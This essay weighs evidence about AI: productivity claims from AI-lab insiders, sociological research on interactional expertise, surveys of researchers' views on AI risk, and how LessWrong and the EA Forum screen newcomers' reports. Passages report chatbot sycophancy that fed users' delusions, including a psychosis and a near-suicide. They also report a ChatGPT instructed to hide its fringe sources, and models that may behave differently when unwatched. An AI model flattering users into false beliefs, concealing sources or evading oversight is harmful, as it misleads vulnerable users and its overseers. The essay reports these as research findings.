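The claim that users can leave AI alone and return to excellent work has held up less well as a general rule. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This supports Marcus's point that one person's successes cannot show how reliable a model is on other tasks. It is also consistent with Shumer's own experience, because building an app and doing research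 for Epoch are different jobs.

People can also use the complaint about old models to dismiss any criticism, since there is nearly always a newer or more expensive model the critic has not tried. The fair response is to repeat the failed task on a current model. Using the best model also does not make someone a good judge of everything about it. The programmers in METR's first trial had the best tools available at the time and still misjudged whether they were saving time.

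### What insiders know

Staff at AI companies are hands-on users of models that nobody else can try, which can make their reports both valuable and very hard to check.

When Anthropic described Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public, it said that staff reported becoming about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it had asked its staff. If the figure meant that AI was as useful as making everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, it would be a sign of very rapid progress. The paper's own guess is about 1.55 times.

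Faster staff do not speed up AI by the same amount, because they still need computers for their experiments. Redwood Research uses a rough formula for progress in AI methods:

progress in methods = (speed-up of staff)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If staff worked four times as fast with the same computers, they would improve their methods about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, so AI overall would advance about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

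AI safety communities often discount such self-reports. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, one member flatly disbelieved an Anthropic survey in which heavy users typically reported doubling their productivity, citing METR's 2025 trial. In May 2026, METR also criticised an Anthropic staff survey, saying that it showed little about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

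Anthropic's records of its engineers' output also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding tools had still more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

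*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

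This was faster than many informed outsiders had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz points out that people inside the labs had been saying for some time that progress was this fast.

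If AI's share of the acceleration made progress 1.8 times as fast, Redwood Research's formula implies that staff were working about 4.2 times as fast. That is close to the figure sceptics had doubted, but it does not prove the earlier survey was right. The survey concerned an older model, the formula's constants are guesses, and METR's lowest and highest estimates would imply that staff were working about 1.2 times and almost 9 times as fast. Still, people who used the 2025 trial to dismiss everything insiders reported would have underestimated how fast AI was advancing. The trial was a good reason to doubt the size of the gains staff felt, but it gave no evidence about what unreleased models could do.

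Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

The company had also sounded more certain in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. This mattered because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*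 (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Insiders who leave

People who resign can speak more freely than a company does in its official reports, though usually without documents. Jacob Coxon resigned and spoke out in 2026. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

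Robinson's old job makes him a good witness to how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, but neither that job nor Coxon's gave practice in forecasting extinction. Outsiders would struggle to test the description "broken" or OpenAI's reply without examples.

Money can bias insiders in either direction. Employees with shares gain if investors think their company's AI is powerful, and lose if a scandal or a new law hurts the business. Coxon gave up shares, which suggests he was sincere, but he could still be wrong, as the programmers in METR's trial were.

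The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of insiders. If one in a thousand employees at a company of 3,000 is alarmed enough to resign and say so publicly, there will be three public resignations, although 99.9 percent of the staff did not resign in protest. The silence of the others is hard to interpret, because worried employees may stay to keep their salaries or to make the company safer. Selection begins even before hiring, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to AI companies. An anonymous survey of all the staff would be better evidence of what insiders believe than any number of resignation letters, provided that most employees answered it.

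### Whether safety researchers are more hands-on

Some people in AI safety communities hope their members will come to know the models better than anyone else. In one EA Forum discussion, a member imagined a future in which the brightest young researchers came to AI safety events because those were the best places to geek out about the latest systems. A developer who experimented with AI agents objected that open-source programmers outside AI safety were at least as hands-on, partly because they were less cautious about what they deployed. The first member answered that they were describing a hope for the future.

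Hours of use do not settle who judges AI better. In METR's 2026 survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains from using it, while METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff were more accurate because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged AI in 2025, but it accepts that they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

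The two groups also get feedback on different things. A developer who sells an AI agent soon hears from customers when it breaks, but has little reason to check whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. Safety researchers look for this, but mostly in tests they designed themselves, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

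## Interactional expertise: talking like a specialist

Safety researchers and software developers also use different words to talk about AI, and listeners often guess from those words how much a speaker knows. Someone fluent in the terms of AI safety sounds as if they have thought hard about AI risk. The Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied how much such fluency shows about a person's expertise, using physicists as their main example.

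### The third wave of science studies

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) took up the research on lay experts such as the Cumbrian farmers. They agreed that technical decisions need people besides credentialed scientists, but complained that sociologists could no longer say where participation should stop.

They divided the history of their subject into waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists treated scientists as authorities, often even outside the scientists' own subjects. From the early 1970s, a second wave of researchers showed that scientists settle disputes partly through ordinary social judgement, which made it hard to explain why a scientist's opinion should count for more than anybody else's. They proposed a third wave that would accept those findings and still separate people who know a subject from people who don't.

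Collins and Evans ignored credentials when they separated experts from the general public. By their standard, a farmer who knows hill sheep is an expert on them, while a physicist with opinions about sheep is a member of the public. They disliked the phrase "lay expertise", because a layman is by definition not an expert, and called such farmers "experience-based experts". They also warned that scientists just outside a speciality hear only simplified accounts of its arguments, so they are often surer of its results than the specialists are.

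Politicians have to choose advisers before scientists agree, so they can't choose by who turns out to be right. Collins and Evans therefore looked for a way to describe what people know now, starting with their own experience of studying scientists. A sociologist on the first day in a laboratory has no expertise in its work and can barely follow a conversation. After years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space and time), Collins could discuss the subject with them over lunch, although he could not do a calculation or help build a detector. This is interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its specialists do without being able to do its work. The physicists also had contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

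The farmers also had contributory expertise, but they did not speak the language of radiation science. Collins and Evans argue that they did not need to, because two groups can combine their knowledge if just one of them learns to talk to the other, and in Cumbria that should have been the scientists. If specialists refuse, someone fluent in both languages can speak for the outsiders. The AIDS activists had no such interpreter and learned the specialists' language themselves.

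### The imitation game

To test whether somebody has interactional expertise, Collins and Evans used the imitation game, which is similar to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. A judge from the specialist group exchanges text messages with two hidden players. One is a member of the group who answers honestly, and the other is a pretender who tries to answer as a member would. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and compares the two sets of answers, then decides which player is the pretender and records how confident they are and why. If many judges do no better than guessing, the pretenders have learned to talk like the group.

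The first experiments of this kind began in 2004 and involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, who can name a musical note without hearing a reference note. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. When they pretended to have normal colour vision, judges could not tell them from people who had it, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Most people without perfect pitch have heard very little about what it is like, and judges who had it could usually tell when they were pretending.

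Collins and Evans then tested people who had been blind from an early age, expecting to find the point at which talk alone was no longer enough. They were surprised not to find it, as they recall in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, presumably because the blind participants had spent their lives listening to sighted people.

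A reviewer in American Scientist found the colour experiments strange, because seeing colours is a normal capacity rather than a form of expertise. This is a fair objection to the label, but the experiments still show that people can learn to talk convincingly about an experience they have never had. Arsal and colleagues point out that some judges ask harder questions than others, and that some people in the blindness experiment played several roles although the analysis treated their results as independent. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Separate judges assessed the descriptions one at a time. This version also produced evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with it.

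### The gravitational-wave test

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins took the test himself in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was his, and two thought he was the real physicist.

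This shows that Collins was hard to spot, but nine judges are too few to show that he was impossible to spot. If each physicist had a 50 percent chance of identifying him, the chance of all nine failing would be about 0.2 percent (0.5⁹). If each had a 20 percent chance, it would be 13 percent, so the test could easily have missed that level of skill. It also helped Collins that the rules banned mathematics, nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and an editor removed obvious signs of style.

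Collins reports that the physicist Alan Sokal, a well-known critic of sociologists who write about science, was struck by Collins's grasp of the physics but said it would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research. A blogger at OpenScience was less impressed, writing in *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* that no scientist would be surprised that a talented amateur could answer questions without mathematics. Collins replied in the comments that trained scientists from outside the field had not managed to do so.

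Collins tested this again in 2015 with eight new questions. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
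|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated their colleagues. They rated astronomers from the same department only slightly higher than the social scientists, which supports Collins and Evans's doubts about scientists who speak outside their speciality.

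The last column matters more to anyone judging a debate from outside. Social scientists with no background in the subject gave everybody between 17 and 20 points and put Collins slightly ahead of the physicists. A physicist from another university did no better at telling them apart, giving marks between 17 and 19. These groups are very small, but they suggest that fluency helps listeners tell a specialist from a plausible amateur only if they already have some fluency themselves.

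### What fluency leaves out

Every question in these tests already had an answer that specialists accepted, and none required a prediction. A high score therefore means that a person gives the answers specialists would give, and those answers are only as accurate as the specialists are.

Fluent people can also be out of date without knowing it. One question in 2015 was why a future detector should go underground. Collins thought the main reason was that changes in air density pull on the detector's mirrors, and he was sure the physicists were wrong. His explanation had been the accepted one about a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins had been going to fewer of their meetings and had missed the change. AI changes faster than gravitational-wave physics, so a person who stops following it closely could keep the vocabulary long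 after their knowledge is out of date.

An argument Collins had in 2000 shows what a fluent outsider can contribute. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with laser instruments four kilometres long. Barish said a 40-metre prototype already had low enough noise, because making the instrument a hundred times longer would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light that the full-size instruments would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add noise, though he thought engineers could deal with it. Collins had found a gap in Barish's reasoning, but their discussion could not settle whether the full-size instruments would work. They detected their first wave in 2015, after an upgrade.

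Specialists also know whom to ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had lost most of his credibility over earlier claims to have found gravitational waves, published a paper linking those findings to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists what they thought of it and found that only he had read it. To an outsider the paper looked as if it might deserve a Nobel prize, and nearly twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. The physicists had dismissed it because Weber wrote it, whereas people in AI safety communities say that readers who can judge an argument should not dismiss it because of who made it.

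Collins calls this skill domain-specific discrimination, and it was the part of his expertise he most missed. He roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people in the e-mails he saved from the first two days after the 2015 detection. A few years earlier he might have known 40. Newcomers who learn about AI safety by reading have the same difficulty, because a post rarely shows how seriously other researchers take its author.

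A field can have skilled, fluent specialists and still be wrong. Collins and Evans accept that experienced astrologers have a skill that an outsider could not convincingly imitate. Researchers could run an imitation game for astrology, and the best pretender would be very good at talking like an astrologer. Collins and Evans exclude astrology from technical decisions because of its content, but admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields are relevant. Much of the dispute over AI risk is about that question. A sceptic can accept that safety researchers are completely fluent in the language of their field and still doubt that it describes anything real.

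### Who gets to frame the question

In 2003, the journal that had published the third-wave paper printed several critical replies. In *Constructing Expertise* (2003), Arie Rip criticised Collins and Evans for starting from "core-sets", the small groups of specialists at the centre of a scientific controversy. Two other critics thought Collins and Evans had overlooked the politics of choosing the question.

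Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, objected that Collins and Evans treated the question as given, leaving only the task of finding people who could answer it. Officials in Cumbria had asked how much caesium was in the sheep. The farmers also wanted to know whether they could trust the institutions responsible for Sellafield, a question that knowing more about caesium would not have answered.

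Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy at Harvard, made a related objection in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that the way institutions frame a problem helps determine who counts as an expert on it, so nobody can pick out the experts first and leave politics until later. In her view, the public takes part in technical decisions to challenge that framing and hold experts to account, as well as to supply knowledge the experts lack.

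Collins and Evans answered by separating the technical and political parts of a decision. Everyone has a right to take part in the political side as a citizen, and a scientist's vote there counts no more than a farmer's. Only the technical side needs a limit on who contributes. They later said their theory can be used against both excessive reliance on science and unlimited suspicion of experts.

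Their answer works well when people agree on the question. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular model can break into a particular network needs someone who understands models and networks, whatever the politics. It works less well for "is AI dangerous?", because people disagree about which danger to discuss. One machine learning researcher who answered a 2025 survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than an evil AI. Someone who thinks the question is only about losing control of AI will look for experts on that and see this researcher's concern as off topic.

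### Vocabulary and concern about AI risk

Severin Field, a research fellow in an AI safety programme in Cambridge, ran the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field examined whether experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry more about catastrophe. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 66 percent of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

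Most respondents did not know two basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The term means the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Fifty-eight percent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. But many respondents were also unfamiliar with some machine learning terms. For 43 percent, these included empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of how machines learn from examples, and for 41 percent, Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. The safety researchers knew less than the others about the harder machine learning terms.

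People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Fifteen percent of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

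Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The same data also fit the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it and learn the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge programme, and people who think the risk isn't real are unlikely to join it.

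Those researchers could explain much of the contrast. About 26 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", so the 15 percent of them who agreed with the statement about turning AI off were only about four people. Around ten respondents were safety researchers, who as a group strongly rejected the statement. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25 percent. The gap with the less familiar group would shrink from 26 percentage points to 16.

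Field's survey also included an experiment that bears on cause and effect. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided catastrophic risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the strongest warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. This result counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the problem to them. It is not decisive, because less than five minutes of reading can't replace months of study, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

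A better test would be to offer a group of machine learning researchers a course on AI safety, admit half of them at random and compare the two halves a year later. If Field is right, the half who took the course should be more worried. That would show that the literature persuades people, but not that the more worried half were better at predicting what AI will do.

### Fluency as an entry test

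In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. That claim is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, yet only 37 percent knew even a little about the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent accepted the idea without being familiar with the term. Anyone who used familiarity with the term to judge who had thought about the subject would have wrongly excluded them.

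A newcomer who knows the standard terms has probably met the standard arguments, so screening people by vocabulary saves regular members from repeating them. But the outsiders with the most to offer may be those who know something the community does not, and they are the least likely to have learned its language. For example, a security engineer who has watched a model work around its restrictions may describe this in the terms of computer security. Field did not measure how often people in AI safety communities dismiss someone for using the wrong words, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

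Collins and Evans's point about the farmers suggests a remedy. If only one side has to learn the other's language, it makes sense for that to be the side that wants the information. A forum member could ask the engineer what the model did and which restrictions it got around, then work out which debate the report belongs to. Someone who knows only the jargon will find these questions harder to answer than someone who was there.

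### When a machine supplies the fluency

Collins needed years of conversation to sound like a physicist, but a language model can now produce similar prose in seconds, on any subject and for anyone. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed how little effort it takes to make such prose misleading. They made two versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, a number in atomic physics that no accepted theory explains. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream, and instructed it to treat them as authoritative and not to reveal where the ideas came from. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic, and writing the instructions would take a few more.

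Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. The altered chatbot said that a deeper law of physics could explain the fine structure constant, and each physicist gave it one mark. They gave six and ten to ordinary ChatGPT, which said that nobody has explained the constant yet. Collins and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that the altered chatbots' long, detailed answers would convince non-specialists, though they did not test this. The 2015 marks suggest they are right, since social scientists with no background in the subject could not tell physicists from other social scientists.

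They also asked several unaltered models to write up an invented discovery, in which a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun was spiralling into a black hole. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about two and a half Suns, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. Newer models would probably catch more such mistakes. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point to a gap that may be harder to close. Physicists learn which papers to ignore mostly by talking to one another in closed groups, and language models cannot access those conversations.

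When language models make fluent writing easier, fluency becomes weaker evidence to forum readers that a writer knows the subject, even if most people use the models honestly. Suppose that 20 percent of newcomers who write about AI risk know the subject well, and that 80 percent of the knowledgeable newcomers write fluently, compared with 20 percent of the others. Fluency is then four times as common among the knowledgeable, so a reader who sees a fluent post should give its writer a 50 percent chance of knowing the subject. If language models raise the two rates to 90 and 70 percent, fluency is only about 1.3 times as common among the knowledgeable, and the chance falls to 24 percent, slightly above the 20 percent a reader would assume before seeing the post.

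This is one reason forums now have rules on AI-written posts. Live conversation is harder to fake, because a judge can follow up on a weak answer before the speaker has time to consult a model. But it takes an expert's time, and the expert has to know the subject well enough to recognise a weak answer.

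## How forums screen reports from new users

Forum moderators can seldom give a stranger that much of an expert's time. Suppose someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for months sees it do something no researcher has described, then opens a LessWrong account and writes it up. Nobody can vote on the report or reply to it until a staff member reads and approves it.

### Review of first posts

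LessWrong's moderators check every new user's first post or comment, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section*. They reject some weak submissions instead of leaving them for members to vote down, because many people would waste time on them first. They usually explain a rejection, and they move rejected submissions to a public page where anyone can look for posts that deserved better. They expect to make mistakes and often disagree with one another. An author who objects can message them or raise the matter in an open discussion thread.

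The moderators hold posts about AI to a high standard because so many newcomers want to write about it. They look for good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or a contribution to an earlier discussion. Common reasons for rejection include ignoring what members have already written, failing to express uncertainty, and misunderstanding how language models work. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, according to *[Feedback please] New User’s Guide to LessWrong*.

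A striking observation counts as new evidence, so moderators could accept it. But its author may not know the earlier discussions and may bury the observation in a long text. One moderator said in the comments that it was impossible to judge a newcomer's fiction from the first few paragraphs, and that there was no time to read it all. A report that depends on a 50-page chat transcript has the same problem.

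Moderators at the EA Forum also check each new user's first post or comment, but they describe this as a measure against spam.

### Chatbots that seem to wake up

By mid-2025, LessWrong was receiving a stream of posts from people who believed they had brought a chatbot to life. One member put the number at 20 to 30 a day. The site's staff requested an essay in response, *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* (Mills, 2025).

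Mills lists the usual signs. The chatbot has chosen a name for itself, often Nova, and thanks the user for its new identity. It tells the user that they are among the first to understand. The user and chatbot may have come up with a new approach to AI alignment, typically involving evolution or recursion, and the chatbot may have suggested posting it on LessWrong.

Mills attributes this to how companies build chatbots. A language model is first trained to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring what a writer is like from a passage. Companies then train it to play one character and to give answers that people rate highly. A user who asks leading questions about consciousness reveals what kind of conversation they want, and the model provides it. Mills quotes one person who had treated the chatbot's consciousness as a working hypothesis and only later recognised that their questions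 and its answers were leading. That person had no history of mental illness but became psychotic about a week after starting and ended up in a mental health facility.

*going nova* describes an informal test of the role-play explanation. A chatbot called Nova insisted that it was a sentient AI in need of help. The writer realised that addressing it as Nova kept the persona going, and told it to leave the role-play and begin its next answer by calling itself a language model developed by OpenAI. It did so immediately, and explained that it had been generating a persona. The test shows how easily a claim of sentience comes and goes, but it is weak evidence about what underlies the claim, because the new instruction was as leading as the earlier conversation.

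The same sycophancy can mislead people who would never believe a chatbot had awakened. Mills warns that models praise almost any coherent idea, so their praise is no evidence of quality. Asking for "brutally honest" criticism does not help, because the model then criticizes everything. Mills advises people to write the idea down without AI, cut it to a few sentences and test it on other people.

One reader replied that the essay had saved their life. They had believed they were talking to a conscious being and that their theory would win rights for machines, and the illusion had almost led them to suicide. A moderator added that the site would not normally accept a first comment like this from a new user but would make an exception.

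### Checking a breakthrough

Other users believe that they and a chatbot have made a scientific discovery. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) was written for them. The warning signs it lists include a long conversation in which the model's replies affirm the discovery, words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence", and a user who has never published peer-reviewed research in the area. The replies may also have described the user's doubts as evidence that the idea is valid.

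eggsyntax recommends showing the work to a different model, from a new account or with memory turned off, and without saying whose work it is. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should not take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. If the idea survives, the next step is to state a testable hypothesis, publish a prediction and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Only then should the user write a short account and ask people for comments.

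A commenter objected that much good science begins without a hypothesis, such as when researchers observe something or build new equipment. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had fooled themselves would take advantage of any exception. The objection matters for reports about models, since "the model did this" is an observation. A better test would be whether someone else can reproduce the behavior, which requires the exact prompts, the model version and the number of attempts, including failures.

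Another commenter doubted that anyone skilled enough to make a real discovery with AI would need this advice. eggsyntax thought that real discoveries were possible, and added that an idea isn't wrong just because a model helped with it. That point matters more now that models have improved, because a 2025 rule of thumb about AI-assisted discoveries may now be too strict.

### A veteran user disagrees

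In the comments on Mills's essay, someone asked whether its explanation also covered the experiences of janus, a pseudonymous writer known on the site for exploring how language models behave. Another commenter replied that the quality of the insights was a big difference. janus then joined the thread, agreeing that models mirror their users but denying that this explained everything.

In March 2024, janus gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a prompt from Twitter that invited it to whisper a secret, and also asked it to sign its true name. The model repeatedly signed as Prometheus, but it also used Nova and a few other names. About a year later, personas called Nova began appearing in OpenAI's GPT-4o. If models only reflected their users, it would be odd for the same name to keep appearing in different conversations and in two companies' models.

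janus argues that the pattern is too specific to come from flattery or from imitating human writing. The case against flattery is the stronger of the two. Both companies probably trained their models on many of the same texts, which could have taught them similar ideas about what an awakened AI would call itself. A researcher could test this by asking for a name in thousands of new conversations, with and without any mention of consciousness, and counting the answers.

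The details in janus's comment counted in its favour, as did janus's reputation. The comment gave a date, a model and the gist of the prompt, and in it janus admitted that the prompt was leading and that Nova had never appeared in that model again. A newcomer could supply all of this, but the same observation from a newcomer in 2024, sent in with a theory about awakened machines, might well have been rejected.

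Someone's employer can also lead others to check their claims for mistakes, though not necessarily to agree. In the same discussion, a researcher at the company AE Studio described an unpublished experiment on a model's internal features related to deception. Strengthening those features made the model deny having subjective experience, and suppressing them made it claim to have some. Mills was delighted that a firm with resources was studying the question. Others were more sceptical. One suggested that the model predicts that AI systems will claim experience, and that changing the deception features merely reverses the answer. Another, who had struggled to get the model to say it was conscious at all, asked for the prompt.

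A commenter who rarely used the site, a former language analyst who now wrote software, had more difficulty. They went through Mills's signs one by one and found that several did not fit, but still could not tell whether their conversations with a model were remarkable. They asked at what point they should just risk embarrassment.

### A post as testimony

Many newcomers also use chatbots to help write their posts. LessWrong used to tell authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to avoid typical AI style. In practice this was close to a ban, and moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. They admitted this in March 2026, when they announced new rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*.

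Authors must now put any text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. They may still use AI for light editing and research. Software estimates whether a model wrote the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, even those from established members. Newcomers are unlikely to get a first post approved if it is mostly labelled AI text.

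The moderators based the policy partly on TsviBT's argument in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that authors should be able to answer for what they publish. An author who let a model write a sentence may reread it and find that they have no confidence in it. Oliver Habryka was especially concerned about phrases such as "I was surprised by X", which describe a feeling nobody had if a model adds them.

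This argument is strong when the author is a hands-on user, because the report is valuable for what that person saw. A model that smooths the wording may remove a doubt or add a detail without readers being able to tell. TsviBT would rather have a clumsy or even mistaken account from someone struggling to describe something true, since readers can often work out what the person meant.

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher in mechanistic interpretability, objected to the new policy in the comments. Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in Nanda's own style, and edits the result. As written, the rules seemed to require the AI label on several of Nanda's popular posts, and many readers would take that label as a sign that they could skip the text. The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was fine and that these posts had scored zero on the detector.

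Nanda then proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. Habryka did not trust people to judge this correctly, because many new users already made such declarations about worthless posts, and even members with high karma (their running total of votes) made the mistake too often. Authors can instead ask the moderators to check a post before publication, which is probably easier for members who know the staff than for someone writing a first post.

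Another critic cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had supplied the words. The policy does not require authors to disclose AI-assisted research. Commenters brought up a post on solar storms that the moderators had featured, whose author had used AI in the research. One reader said an expert had found most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator conceded that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he thought that its main point held and that most complaints about the use of AI were misguided.

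### Labels instead of rejection

The EA Forum's moderators (2026) chose a milder rule. They had first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but some disclosed uses that did not matter, while others posted low-effort AI writing and said they had substantially edited it. Since 3 July 2026, Pangram, a commercial detector, has scored each new post. The post then either carries no label or is labelled partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can see the label while drafting and ask the moderators to change it.

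The moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" in their own use, but published no error rates. They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would not be labeled. Readers can use the labels to decide what to read, although the moderators also make poor posts less visible.

EA Forum readers disagreed about whether the wording deserved this attention. One pointed out that people can repeat a model's errors in their own words or use a model to express carefully checked research. A second said that votes could deal with bad research but not reveal whether a human was speaking, and that people have a right to know.

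Both forums' rules place a burden on people who write in a second language. Mills advises them to use a model only for obvious typos, because experienced readers now forgive broken English more readily than prose that sounds like a chatbot. One non-native speaker compared refusing a machine's help to a lumberjack refusing a chainsaw. This commenter accepted the advice but found it hard to follow, since awkward English also makes a bad impression.

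The EA Forum encourages such writers to have a model point out grammatical mistakes, and allows them to have it redraft the whole text. But a detector that recognises a model's style cannot distinguish content the model invented from content it translated. A careful observer who writes in Polish and translates with AI may therefore get the same label as someone who generated a report from a single prompt.

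### When one report in 500 is true

Moderators can screen reports well and still publish mostly false ones when true reports are rare. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 new users each report something striking about a model, and 20 of the reports (1 in 500) are true. Moderators approve 90 percent of the true reports, which is 18, and 5 percent of the 9,980 false ones, which is 499. Only 18 of the 517 published reports, or about 3.5 percent, are true.

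The table compares this screener with no screening and with a stricter screener, who passes half the true reports and 0.5 percent of the false ones. It assumes that members spend an hour on each published report.

| Screening | True reports published | False reports published | Share that are true | Hours of reading per true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% | 500 |
| Ordinary | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | 29 |
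| Harsh | 10 | 50 | 17% | 6 |

The ordinary screener publishes eight more true reports than the harsh one but requires 457 more hours, or about 57 hours for each additional report. The harsh screener loses half of the true reports, but it is still the better choice if a typical true report is worth less than 57 hours to the forum. A report that a model calls itself Nova may not be worth that much time, but evidence that a model hides its actions from users could be worth thousands of hours.

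The same arithmetic can justify giving a known explorer's reports more attention. Suppose that one in five of that person's striking reports is true. A report that passes the ordinary screener then has an 82 percent chance of being true, compared with 3.5 percent for a stranger's, even if the two are equally well written.

Real submissions, unlike the example, can also be partly true. Someone who writes that a chatbot named itself Nova and has become conscious may be right about the name and wrong about its being conscious. A moderator has good reason to reject the post. But hundreds of such posts are evidence that the model tends to behave this way, and a moderator who judges them one at a time could miss the pattern.

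Nobody knows how many rejected reports are right, because few people investigate them. In the example, the ordinary screener rejects 9,483 reports, of which only two are true. Someone could read rejected reports for weeks, find only mistaken ones, and wrongly conclude that the screener never rejects a true report.

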